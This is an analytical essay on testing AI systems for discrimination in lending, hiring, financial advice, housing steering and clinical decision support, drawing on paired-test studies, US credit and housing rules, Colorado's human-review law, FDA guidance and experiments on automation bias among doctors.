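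A gap in a paired test is also hard to classify legally. Changing the name changed the decision, which looks like disparate treatment, but nobody at the lender intended it. Before July, a plaintiff who couldn't prove intent could use the effects test. For non-housing credit, that option now depends on state law or on persuading a court to reject the bureau's interpretation.

### Wording and chance in complaint decisions

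A model can react to how applicants write even if they don't state their race, sex or class. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this on 1,000 customer complaints about financial companies from a public CFPB database. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers of different ages, levels of education, social classes and places, without changing the facts. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, then decided whether each complaint deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy or money.

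Styles associated with older, college-educated and wealthier people received slightly more generous remedies. No group's rate of monetary awards differed from its counterpart's by more than half a percentage point. The largest gap was between high-school and college styles, with a ratio of 0.947, well above the four-fifths threshold.

Individual complaints were much less stable. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 6.3% with GPT-5 mini. For GPT-5 mini, 22.9% of complaints got money in some of the 36 styles but not in others. Most of this instability did not consistently favour any group. Priest estimated that the styles' consistent effects accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in Jev's outputs for the same complaint. Most of the rest came from which model rewrote the complaint and the particular wording it produced.

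The rewriting models changed some facts. Two other models used as auditors flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites, but the instability remained among versions that neither flagged. Relevant facts, such as a documented bank error, also affected all three deciding systems far more than style did. Priest did not vary race or dialect, and he could not say which remedies were correct.

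A disparate-impact test cannot detect a model's sensitivity to wording if it hurts as many women as men, because the effects cancel in the group averages and the ratio between them stays near 1. Antidiscrimination law doesn't generally forbid arbitrary decisions, but someone who loses a refund because of a turn of phrase still has a reasonable complaint. Priest recommends reporting group gaps and individual instability separately. That would suit a case where a model reads an applicant's letter about freelance earnings along with her bank statements.

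### When the model only writes for a decider

*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* points out that disparate-impact tests suit AI because outcomes are easier to observe than intentions. When a model only summarises a file for somebody else, the outcome comes later, from a human decision. Comparing the quality of the summaries between groups, as evaluators may be tempted to do, can therefore be seriously misleading.

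The first of four experiments in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) showed how disparate-impact testing can go wrong. A hypothetical employer receives résumés for a social work job and uses a language model to write a short summary of each. A hiring manager reads the summary before deciding whether to offer an interview.

The researchers had GPT-4o write 250 résumés without names, based on randomly chosen characteristics such as age, education, personality and hobbies, but nothing closely related to race or ethnicity. They then made four copies of each, identical except for a stereotypically white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name and a matching email address. Five small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, summarised all 1,000 résumés.

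The researchers measured quality with ROUGE, a common score that compares the words in a summary with those in a reference summary. A much larger model, Llama 3 70B, generated the references. Llama 2 7B had the highest average score, and every model's scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of each other. An employer that looked only at these results could have chosen Llama 2 and claimed that no less discriminatory model was available.

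The researchers then gave the summaries to another language model acting as the hiring manager. When it used Llama 2's summaries, it selected white candidates for interviews at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates with the same résumés. With summaries from Gemma 2 2B, the largest gap between groups was under 2%.

The simulated manager could see the candidates' names, so the bias might have come from the manager rather than the summaries. To check, the researchers had Llama 2 summarise the résumés with the names removed and added the names only when the manager read the summaries. The decisions became significantly less biased, so most of the gap seems to have come from Llama 2's summaries.

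One pair of summaries by the model Qwen 2 shows how ROUGE could miss this. The summary for "John Harris" called him compassionate and described his community projects and his use of photography and storytelling in therapy. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" was about a quarter shorter and less positive. It had the better ROUGE score, 0.42 against 0.33, but only Harris got the interview. When the researchers compared summaries on length, positive tone, and words suggesting emotional intelligence or reliability, Gemma 2 was fairer than Llama 2 on every measure.

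The experiment is good evidence that equal ROUGE scores don't guarantee equal treatment, but much weaker evidence about the size of the gap in real hiring. The summarising models were small even by 2024 standards and are now far behind the best models. A real manager might ignore the summary, correct for its tone or be more biased than the simulated one. Zollo and colleagues did not intend the simulation to be realistic. If the 5% is a difference in percentage points, it amounts to only 12 or 13 of 250 résumés.

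A gap of that size could pass or fail the four-fifths screen, depending on what share of candidates the manager interviews. If the manager interviews 50% of white candidates and 45% of Hispanic ones, the ratio is 0.90. At 20% and 15%, it is 0.75. The same summaries could therefore pass the screen at an employer with many openings and fail it at a selective one.

Zollo and colleagues argue that existing discrimination law cannot apply directly to a model whose output does not resemble a decision. This is right about the summary itself, but the employer still decides whom to interview, and plaintiffs can challenge its interview rates however it chose the candidates. They can also challenge the lender whose loan officers read generated pages. Proving that the text caused the disparity is harder. The 2015 housing decision requires a plaintiff to connect a disparity to a particular policy, and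 the lender could blame its officers' individual judgment or differences between the applicants.

The lender could measure the generated page's effect on the approval gap by randomly choosing which files include one. Suppose officers who see only the original documents approve 58% of white applicants and 46% of Black applicants, while those who also see the page approve 60% and 42%. The page then widens the gap by 6 points, from 12 to 18. But with 1,000 applications from each group in each arm, the standard error of that estimate would be about 3 points, so 4,000 files would barely distinguish the page's effect from chance. A small lender might need years to collect that many. Comparing the pages' length and tone between groups would be much faster, but the lender would have to assume that those features affect officers' decisions.

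### Less discriminatory prompts

For a risk score, searching for a less discriminatory alternative means fitting other models, perhaps with different inputs, and comparing their accuracy and approval gaps. With a generative model, a lender can create an alternative by rewriting one sentence of the model's instructions. For example, the lender could ask the model to judge freelance income over two years, list strengths before weaknesses, or keep every summary to the same length. Since these changes cost almost nothing, the lender would struggle to argue that trying a few is unreasonable.

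The simplest change to try is removing the name. In the résumé experiment, this removed much of the gap without hiding anything relevant to the job. It would help less with the freelance rule or with cues in an applicant's own writing. Priest tried rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style before the model decided. This cut GPT-4o mini's education gap by 94% and its social class gap by 87%, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make decisions about individual complaints detectably more stable. A lender would have to test the change with the model it uses.

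A lender that tries many prompts can also fool itself. Suppose it writes 100 versions of its instructions, all of which really produce an approval gap of 5 percentage points. It measures each on a sample small enough that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest of 100 measured gaps will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations below the true figure:

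5 − 2.5 × 2 = 0

The lender would then choose a prompt that seemed to eliminate the gap but hadn't changed it. Zollo and colleagues use the term "d-hacking" for choosing, deliberately or not, a test that makes a system look fair. Testing the chosen prompt on held-out files would expose the mistake.

An alternative must also serve the lender's purpose, which is hard to check when the output is a page of prose. If the model returns "approve" or "decline", the lender can compare two prompts on old loans. If it only writes a summary, the lender needs another measure of usefulness, and ROUGE is a poor one. A lender could reject almost any fairer prompt on the grounds that its officers found the summaries less helpful.

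Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters more than it does for risk scores. Under Title VII, the worker has to identify an alternative, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the employer's prompt. According to the Mortgage Bankers Association, New Jersey's rule requires a home lender to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. No lender could prove this for every possible prompt. A workable rule would require the lender to test a reasonable number of plausible changes, keep the results and use the least discriminatory version that still serves its purpose.

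Choosing prompts by their effect on racial groups carries its own legal risk. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), a city had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates qualified at roughly twice the rate of Black and Hispanic ones. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, since the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. But the court allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for everyone. Under that distinction, a lender can probably compare neutral prompts on old files before using any of them, but it cannot tell the model to approve more applicants of a particular race.

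Another alternative is not to generate the page. If a randomised trial showed that loan officers refused more Black applicants when they read the page and were no better at avoiding defaults, the lender could serve the same purpose by giving them the score and the original documents instead.

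## Unequal advice to people who decide for themselves

The applicant's lender can compare how often it approves men and women, but the supplier of the chatbot on her phone has no approval rates to compare because it doesn't approve applications. The chatbot can still treat people unequally. For example, it can tell women to wait a year more often than it tells men with the same finances, or suggest different neighbourhoods to people with different names.

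The supplier could count how often the chatbot tells each group to wait. Suppose 30% of the women and 20% of the men who ask get this advice. If these were a lender's refusal rates, the women would clearly have done worse. But waiting may be good advice, and the women who asked may have had weaker credit records, so the gap alone doesn't show which group got the better service.

An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to compare accuracy, the content of recommendations, tone or outcomes. A chatbot might misstate the minimum down payment more often to one group. The content of its recommendations, which the largest recent tests compare, can differ even when every fact is right. Tone can also differ, as when two replies recommend applying but only one dwells on the risk of refusal. The user's eventual outcome, such as whether she gets a loan and at what rate, matters most to her, but the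 supplier rarely sees it, and it depends on whether she follows the advice.

### Salary advice for women and men

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran paired tests on advice about negotiating a job offer. They based their first 6,000 requests on prompts that professionals had written for an AI negotiation coach. Each request stated whether the user was a man or a woman, and the qualifications stayed the same. The recommended salary was on average $2,408 higher for men. Women received 80% of the replies that mentioned childcare support, and men received 89% of the mentions of client engagement.

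For the second experiment, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and sent 80,000 requests to four models, signalling gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. The models also ranked 25 employment terms by how hard the candidate should push for them, and the rankings of 24 terms differed significantly by gender.

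The researchers reported these differences as odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means a term ranked higher for women. The last column below gives a rough translation. If half of the men's lists placed the term above some point in the ranking, the column shows what share of the women's lists would have done the same.

| Term | Odds ratio | Share of women's lists, if men's is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
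| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | 38% |

No prompt mentioned children or a wish for flexible work. Born and colleagues also asked 500 US adults which terms they associated with breadwinners and which with caregivers, and the differences in the models' advice closely followed those associations.

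A woman who received this advice would probably see nothing wrong with it, because remote work and parental leave are reasonable things to ask for. She would notice the difference only if she saw the reply to an otherwise identical man, and a chatbot user has only her own conversation. An employer, by contrast, has records of what it offered each candidate.

The experiments did not test whether anyone followed the advice or earned less as a result. All the names in the second experiment were stereotypically white, and none of the four models is among the strongest available in late 2026. The gap varied tenfold between models, so a supplier can't infer its own model's gap from another's.

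### Differences that begin with the question

Paired tests hold the question constant, so they miss the effect of men and women asking different questions. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write prompts asking for advice on spending and investing, then sent the usable prompts to GPT-5.2. The model advised men to put a larger share of their savings into diversified stock funds than it advised women to.

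To find out why, the researchers took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man" at random. About a third of the gap came from the label and two-thirds from what men and women had written. Suppose the average recommendation is 66% in stock funds for men and 60% for women. If every prompt had the same label, a gap of 4 points would remain. A paired test, which changes only the label on a prompt, would find only the other 2 points.

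Choukhmane and colleagues then simulated people who followed the model's advice throughout their working lives. Average wealth at 60 was about 5% higher with prompts written by men than by women. The gap was similar for people with high and low financial literacy, and for those who had and hadn't used AI for financial guidance before. Labels stating the user's race left the recommendations essentially unchanged. The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

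It is hard to say whether the two-thirds of the gap that comes from the prompts is unfair. If a woman writes that she dislikes risk, she has asked for a lower share of stocks, but if she has only left out her savings or retirement date, a good adviser would ask for them. A more structured prompt improved some of GPT-5.2's advice, such as how well it kept spending steady after a job loss, so a chatbot that first asked everyone the same few questions might close part of the gap without any rule about gender.

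Advice can also be unequal in scope. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) describes models that gave men in India comprehensive tax and estate planning, including trusts, and gave women narrower tips on saving tax, which could all be accurate and still leave them less informed. When the models recommended learning new skills, they directed women more often than men towards basic or traditionally feminine ones.

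### Earlier tests of names, neighbourhoods and symptoms

Many earlier tests varied the person the user asked about. Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* describes one in which Stanford researchers asked models what to offer for a used car or bicycle. The models suggested paying more when the seller's name sounded white, which shows that advice can harm someone outside the conversation. In another test, GPT-4 was less likely to recommend advanced imaging such as MRI for Black patients than for white patients with the same symptoms. That test used case descriptions written to train clinicians, so it is better evidence about AI that advises doctors than about AI that advises patients.

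In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI instead varied the user's name and compared ChatGPT's replies to the same requests. It found no difference in overall quality, and fewer than 1% of the differences between replies reflected a harmful stereotype. That is reassuring about single replies, but it may not be enough. In the salary experiments, no single suggestion about parental leave is a harmful stereotype, and the pattern appears only across thousands of replies.

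Eric Justin Liu and colleagues found in *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024) that GPT-4 recommended different neighbourhoods to home seekers who stated different races. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues changed the style of patients' messages, for example by adding typing errors or uncertain phrasing. The models became more likely to tell patients to manage their symptoms at home, and they made more mistakes for women. The evidence on dialect is less direct because it concerns judgments about speakers, not advice to them. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Developers have since replaced all the models used in these tests.

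### What the chatbot remembers

Many chatbots now store facts from past conversations and add them to the context of new ones. The applicant might have mentioned her divorce or her church in March and asked about mortgages in October. She wouldn't know whether the earlier conversation had changed the later advice.

*The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding, using questions whose right answer does not depend on who is asking. Adding a stored profile of the user significantly changed the performance of 11 models, nearly all for the worse. The models also changed their answers more often when the profile described a disadvantaged person. This difference in accuracy is easier to condemn than a difference in content, because nobody benefits from a wrong answer. The study recommends that developers run this kind of test before adding stored memory to a system.

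A model's bias can also depend on how it gets information about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of cue, including direct statements, names and chat histories. Most gaps between age groups were close to zero. But on questions about personal disputes, the gap between users aged 35 to 54 and those over 55 reversed when the cue was a human-written chat history instead of a stated age. A supplier that tests only stated ages could therefore get the direction of the bias wrong for users whose age the chatbot infers from old conversations.

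### When different advice is proper

Suppose two people, aged 31 and 63, each ask how to invest $50,000 for retirement, and the chatbot recommends that the younger one put a much larger share in stocks. This is ordinary financial planning, since the younger person has decades to recover from a fall in the market. In simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, the share of stocks GPT-5.2 recommended declined after age 45. Under a rule requiring identical answers, at least one of these people would get bad advice. The supplier could also comply by giving everyone the same vague reply.

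But age is mostly a stand-in for when the user will need the money. If the 63-year-old has a comfortable pension and wants to leave the $50,000 to a grandchild, the advice given to the 31-year-old may suit him better. A chatbot given only his age should ask about his plans, or at least state its assumptions.

Religion is a harder case because it doesn't change the arithmetic. If a user writes that he is Muslim and wants to avoid paying interest, the chatbot should describe Islamic home finance, in which the financier typically buys the house or a share of it and the customer pays rent or instalments. But if a user called Mohammed asks how to finance a house and the chatbot leaves out ordinary mortgages, it has inferred his beliefs from his name, and he may pay more because he never compared the alternatives.

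A user who once mentioned going to a mosque but has said nothing about interest falls in between. Some Muslims take ordinary mortgages and some don't. The best reply would explain ordinary mortgages as fully as for anyone else and add that interest-free options exist. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a similar sample instruction for factual questions, which lets a model personalise the framing and examples "even if the core answer is the same for everyone". Another sample instruction in the paper is to always look for connections to the user's background, which seems much more likely to produce the reply that Mohammed got.

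A workable principle is that a protected characteristic may change the advice when it changes the facts, such as whether the user meets a product's minimum age, or when the user has made it relevant. The model should not use it to guess a preference the user hasn't expressed.

The main objection is that group averages contain real information. Women may on average care more about flexible hours, so a model that ranks flexible hours higher for women may give more of them what they want. Born and colleagues reply that applying an average to someone who has revealed nothing about herself is statistical discrimination, even if the average is right. They also cite research in which the gender difference in preferences for family-friendly terms shrank once people saw the long-term cost in pay. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of averages in 1978, when it ruled that an employer could not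 make women pay more into a pension plan because women live longer. The ruling applies to employers, not chatbots, but its reasoning fits advice well, especially since a chatbot can find out what a user wants by asking one question.

An evaluator can tell tailoring from stereotyping by adding the missing fact to both versions of a prompt. If a man and a woman both write that they have no children and want the highest possible pay, a model that was only inferring their preferences should now give them similar advice. If the salary gap remains, preferences can't explain it. The evaluator has to run each version many times and compare averages.

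### Discouraging people from applying for credit

The closest rule in credit law is Regulation B's ban on discouraging applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects people who apply for credit, so a lender could evade it by discouraging people before they applied. The Federal Reserve closed this gap in 1975. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which also removed the effects test, gives the example of a sign offering credit only to applicants under 65.

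Before the 2026 rule took effect on 21 July, a creditor could not make a statement that "would discourage on a prohibited basis a reasonable person" from applying. Now the creditor must know, or have reason to know, that the statement would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the ban now covers only words and images directed at applicants or prospective applicants, and no longer "acts or practices". The CFPB argued that the old version had covered ordinary business decisions, such as where to open branches, and had made lenders afraid to speak. It acknowledged that the change might lead some consumers not to apply for credit.

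Suppose the applicant uses the lender's own chatbot, which tells 30% of women and 20% of men with identical finances to wait. Under the old wording, she could argue that the chatbot had discouraged her because of her sex and use the paired test as evidence. Under the new wording, her claim would depend on what a reasonable person would believe after reading the reply. If the reply mentions only her missed card payment, that person would believe the payment was the problem, and the lender would probably not have broken the rule. A more plausible stated reason would give the lender more protection.

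Unequal encouragement is even harder to challenge. If the chatbot urges men to apply and gives women only neutral information, the new commentary protects the lender. It says that encouraging one group "cannot discourage other consumers who were not the intended recipients", and each reply in a private chat is intended only for the person in that chat.

The rule still covers cruder cases. The CFPB kept its example of telling a retired person not to bother applying, which a chatbot could easily say, and its ban on interview scripts that discourage applications on a prohibited basis. A lender's standing instructions to its chatbot closely resemble an interview script, so instructions to be cautious with older customers would be risky. Steptoe, another law firm, expects chatbots to become a main source of discouragement claims. That seems right for replies that mention a protected characteristic,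 but the salary experiments suggest that most unequal advice won't mention one.

The new rule may also make lenders less willing to test for unequal advice. Regulation B protects the results of certain voluntary compliance tests from use in lawsuits, and the CFPB deleted the words that expressly extended this protection to claims by prospective applicants. The CFPB said it intended no substantive change, but state attorneys general warned that lenders would stop testing how they treat people who haven't applied yet, which is what a paired test of a chatbot examines.

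The lender is liable for what its own chatbot tells customers, even if it rents the underlying model. A referral service, which also counts as a creditor for this ban, could be liable for a chatbot that turned people away. The company that supplies the general-purpose chatbot on her phone is normally neither a lender nor a referral service, so Regulation B would not make it liable if the chatbot told her to wait. That could change if the company began regularly referring users to lenders.

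Both lawsuits against the 2026 rule also challenge the narrower ban on discouragement. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the parties in the first lawsuit will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Plaintiffs can also cite a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court held that the act itself covers discouraging prospective applicants. For mortgages, they may not need Regulation B. Housing regulations have long barred lenders from giving people different information about home loans because of sex, race or religion, and that wording describes the 30% and 20% much better.

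### Steering in housing

Suppose the applicant asks a chatbot where to look for a house. The US housing department's regulations, *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act*, prohibit steering, or restricting someone's choice of home, by words or conduct, because of race, religion, sex or another protected characteristic. Steering includes exaggerating a neighbourhood's drawbacks, failing to mention its attractions, or telling a buyer that she would not be comfortable with the residents. The content of advice can therefore violate the regulations even if nobody refuses to sell her a house.

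In April 2026 HUD's head of fair housing told the industry how he would enforce this ban. Trainor (2026), in *AS Trainor's DCL on Neighborhood Crime Data and School Quality*, wrote that estate agents may discuss crime and schools if they give everyone the same information, and that steering requires unequal treatment and discriminatory intent. He cited a court's observation that a broker who steers every customer to the same neighbourhood is not guilty of racial steering. The National Association of Realtors agreed that buyers should have access to accurate data on both subjects. As of July, HUD's regulations still allowed liability for a discriminatory effect without intent.

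A paired test measures unequal treatment directly. Suppose an evaluator sends the same question 200 times under each of two names, one more common among white Americans and one among Black Americans. If the chatbot recommends a particular suburb in 120 replies to the first name and 80 to the second, chance is a very unlikely explanation. When a human agent treats matched buyers this differently, a court can infer that the agent meant to. With a chatbot, the test shows that the name changed the advice, but not that anyone intended it. Brookings suggests that intent may be easier to infer when a company knows its system causes disparities and keeps using it. A company that received these results and changed nothing would therefore have difficulty denying intent.

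A brokerage or property site that offered such a chatbot would be the most obvious defendant. HUD's definition of a person covers individuals, companies and other organisations but not software, so the company could hardly blame the chatbot as a separate agent. If an outside firm ran the chatbot, the brokerage could still be liable if it knew or should have known about the steering and had the power to correct it but did not do so promptly.

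The supplier of a general-purpose chatbot is a harder case. HUD's separate ban on discriminatory statements does not cover the supplier, because it applies only to people engaged in selling or renting homes. The text of the steering rule has no such limit and covers words used "in connection with seeking" a home. A court could read that to include a chatbot that recommends suburbs, but the supplier would reply that it has restricted nothing, since the applicant can ask for more suggestions or look at a map.

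## Human review of generated recommendations

A woman refused by a lender may be able to ask a person to review the decision, but she has nobody to appeal to if a chatbot gives her worse advice because of her name. Lawmakers relied heavily on human reviewers when they wrote rules for risk scores. A reviewer can consider what the score leaves out, such as a letter about freelance work, and can take responsibility for the result. Providing a reviewer can even keep a lender outside California's rules and Article 22 of the GDPR.

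Human review can involve three separate requirements. A person must be present before the decision takes effect, must be able to see the basis of the output, such as the inputs and reasons, and must have both the authority and the evidence to overrule it. The third is the hardest to meet. A loan officer who signs every page that arrives meets only the first. A staff-facing advisor always has a human reader, so requiring someone to be present adds no protection.

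### Colorado's right to a meaningful review

The Colorado General Assembly combined all three demands in its definition of "meaningful human review". The deployer must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the input categories and the principal factors behind it.

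For a refused mortgage applicant, the primary evidence would include her bank statements and her letter. A reviewer who only rereads the generated page has not met the standard, because that page is the output under review. The principal factors are harder to supply. A scorecard shows them as points lost, but the reasons on a generated page may not reflect what produced the recommendation.

Nobody can tell from one file whether a reviewer accepts the system's recommendations without checking them. Even if a reviewer upholds 97 of 100 refusals, the refusals may have been right, or the reviewer may have stopped reading the files. A lender could find out by adding test files with planted errors, such as an income of $84,000 entered as $48,000, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

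The right to human review is narrower than the definition suggests. It arises only after an adverse outcome, only on request, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The definition does not bar the officer who refused the loan from reviewing the decision. Applicants cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after allowing 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature budgeted for 0.4 of a full-time post for the extra work in the first year.

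The right also does not apply to most medical decisions. The act largely exempts health care providers subject to federal privacy law, except in their employment decisions, and it exempts medical devices under federal oversight.

### When clinical software escapes device regulation

In medicine, federal law makes a clinician's ability to see the basis of a recommendation a condition for avoiding regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted clinical decision support software, meaning programs that help clinicians decide, if its maker intends it:

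1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about a patient or in general;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition; and
4. to enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", and so not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

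*Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) explains how developers can meet the criterion on independent review. It recommends describing the system's method, the data behind it and the studies that validated it, and showing clinicians which patient information is known or missing. One example is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Although its developer trained it on 100,000 cases, the tool remains a device because the clinician cannot see which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation.

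A hospital could build a generative advisor that retrieves current guidelines and shows how a patient's record matches them, which is close to what the FDA recommends. But the hospital could say little about the enormous amount of text the developer used to train the underlying model. This may not disqualify the advisor, since the FDA accepts alternative approaches. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion regardless, because the clinician has no time for review. The FDA links this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, which increases under time pressure.

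The criterion concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, so a developer might meet it by displaying sources even if no doctor ever opens them. The FDA adds only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on what counts as a recommendation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a law blog comparison of the old and new guidance, quotes the passages the FDA removed. Under the 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave the clinician a single output instead of a list of options, or a risk score for a specific disease. Under the new guidance, a specific output or directive still fails the recommendation criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules (enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

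The agency's examples include a score that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test. The same score stays under oversight if it predicts an event within 24 hours, or if it uses genetic data with no established relevance. Another example, which comes close to a staff-facing generative advisor, turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a clinician then revises. The discretion doesn't apply if the software uses information that nobody can trace to accepted sources. That may be true of a general-purpose model answering from its training alone.

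Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance changed. Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift and points out that the FDA kept many of its policies (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since poorly validated risk scores could harm patients. The four criteria are the same, because only Congress can change them. But a company may now be able to sell a risk score without review even if the FDA would have regulated it in 2022, at least until the agency withdraws its enforcement discretion.

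### A number or three paragraphs

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe a drug that lowers cholesterol. One system reports that the patient has a 31% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Another writes three fluent paragraphs that recommend the drug and cite two guidelines.

Only validation on many other patients can show whether the 31% is accurate, but the doctor can check in a minute whether the patient's blood pressure and smoking history are correct. The doctor can also consider whether something outside the inputs, such as a parent's early death, matters in her case.

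A generated recommendation gives the doctor much more to inspect than a percentage does, and its reasons are easier for an expert to dispute. If it describes the patient as a smoker but the patient quit in 2012, the doctor can see both the mistake and the conclusion that depended on it. If it cites a guideline for people under 75 and the patient is 80, the doctor can reject the argument without any statistics.

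However, checking the text takes time. If it contains 12 facts that take half a minute each and two citations that take four minutes each, a full check takes 14 minutes, and the doctor may save little time by using the system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Checking every statement also does not reveal what the text leaves out.

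A doctor can check individual facts more easily in a generated recommendation than in a risk score, but has less reason to check the score, because researchers may already have tested it on other patients. The doctor's review then adds to that testing. Generated recommendations often haven't been tested this way, so the doctor has to make up for the missing tests when reviewing each patient's recommendation.

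### Experiments with wrong advice

Short outputs can still mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a category they believed an AI product had suggested. When the category was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among the most experienced.

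In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations from GPT-4 help radiologists make correct diagnoses. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three GPT-4 outputs: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone. The other two formats brought no significant gain.

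The table shows how often radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's diagnosis or the first entry on its list. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct.

| What the radiologist saw | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

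Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. Radiologists caught more errors with the reasoning than with the list, but they followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the nearly bare diagnosis. Part of the gain may have come from GPT-4's accuracy, which was 80% when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that controlled for correctness, but it had no significant effect when the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. The 30% is a rough figure because the reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four cases.

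The result for lists raises doubts about the FDA's guidance, which still accepts a list of options more readily than a single answer. The evidence is limited because the experiment used images, which fall outside the exemption, and the list's first entry was wrong in only seven cases. But the experiment provides no evidence that a list makes the reader more independent.

Citations can also both help and mislead reviewers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

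In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. Physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions. Those who thought at least one citation supported the system's answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so some who already found it persuasive may have rated its sources generously. The citations were also informative on average, since the system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found support and on 65.8% of the rest. Trusting a supported answer was therefore sensible, but it failed when the system was wrong and its sources looked convincing.

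A reviewer who agrees with a system's wrong recommendation might have made the same error without seeing it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with live AI suggestions. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it still matched it 38.8% of the time, presumably because difficult cases produce similar errors in people and software.

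The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and one author works for the system's maker. The comparison still supports the Chamber of Commerce, which objected to Colorado's presumption on the ground that an officer can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it.

### Training, warnings and timing

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's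 summary service.

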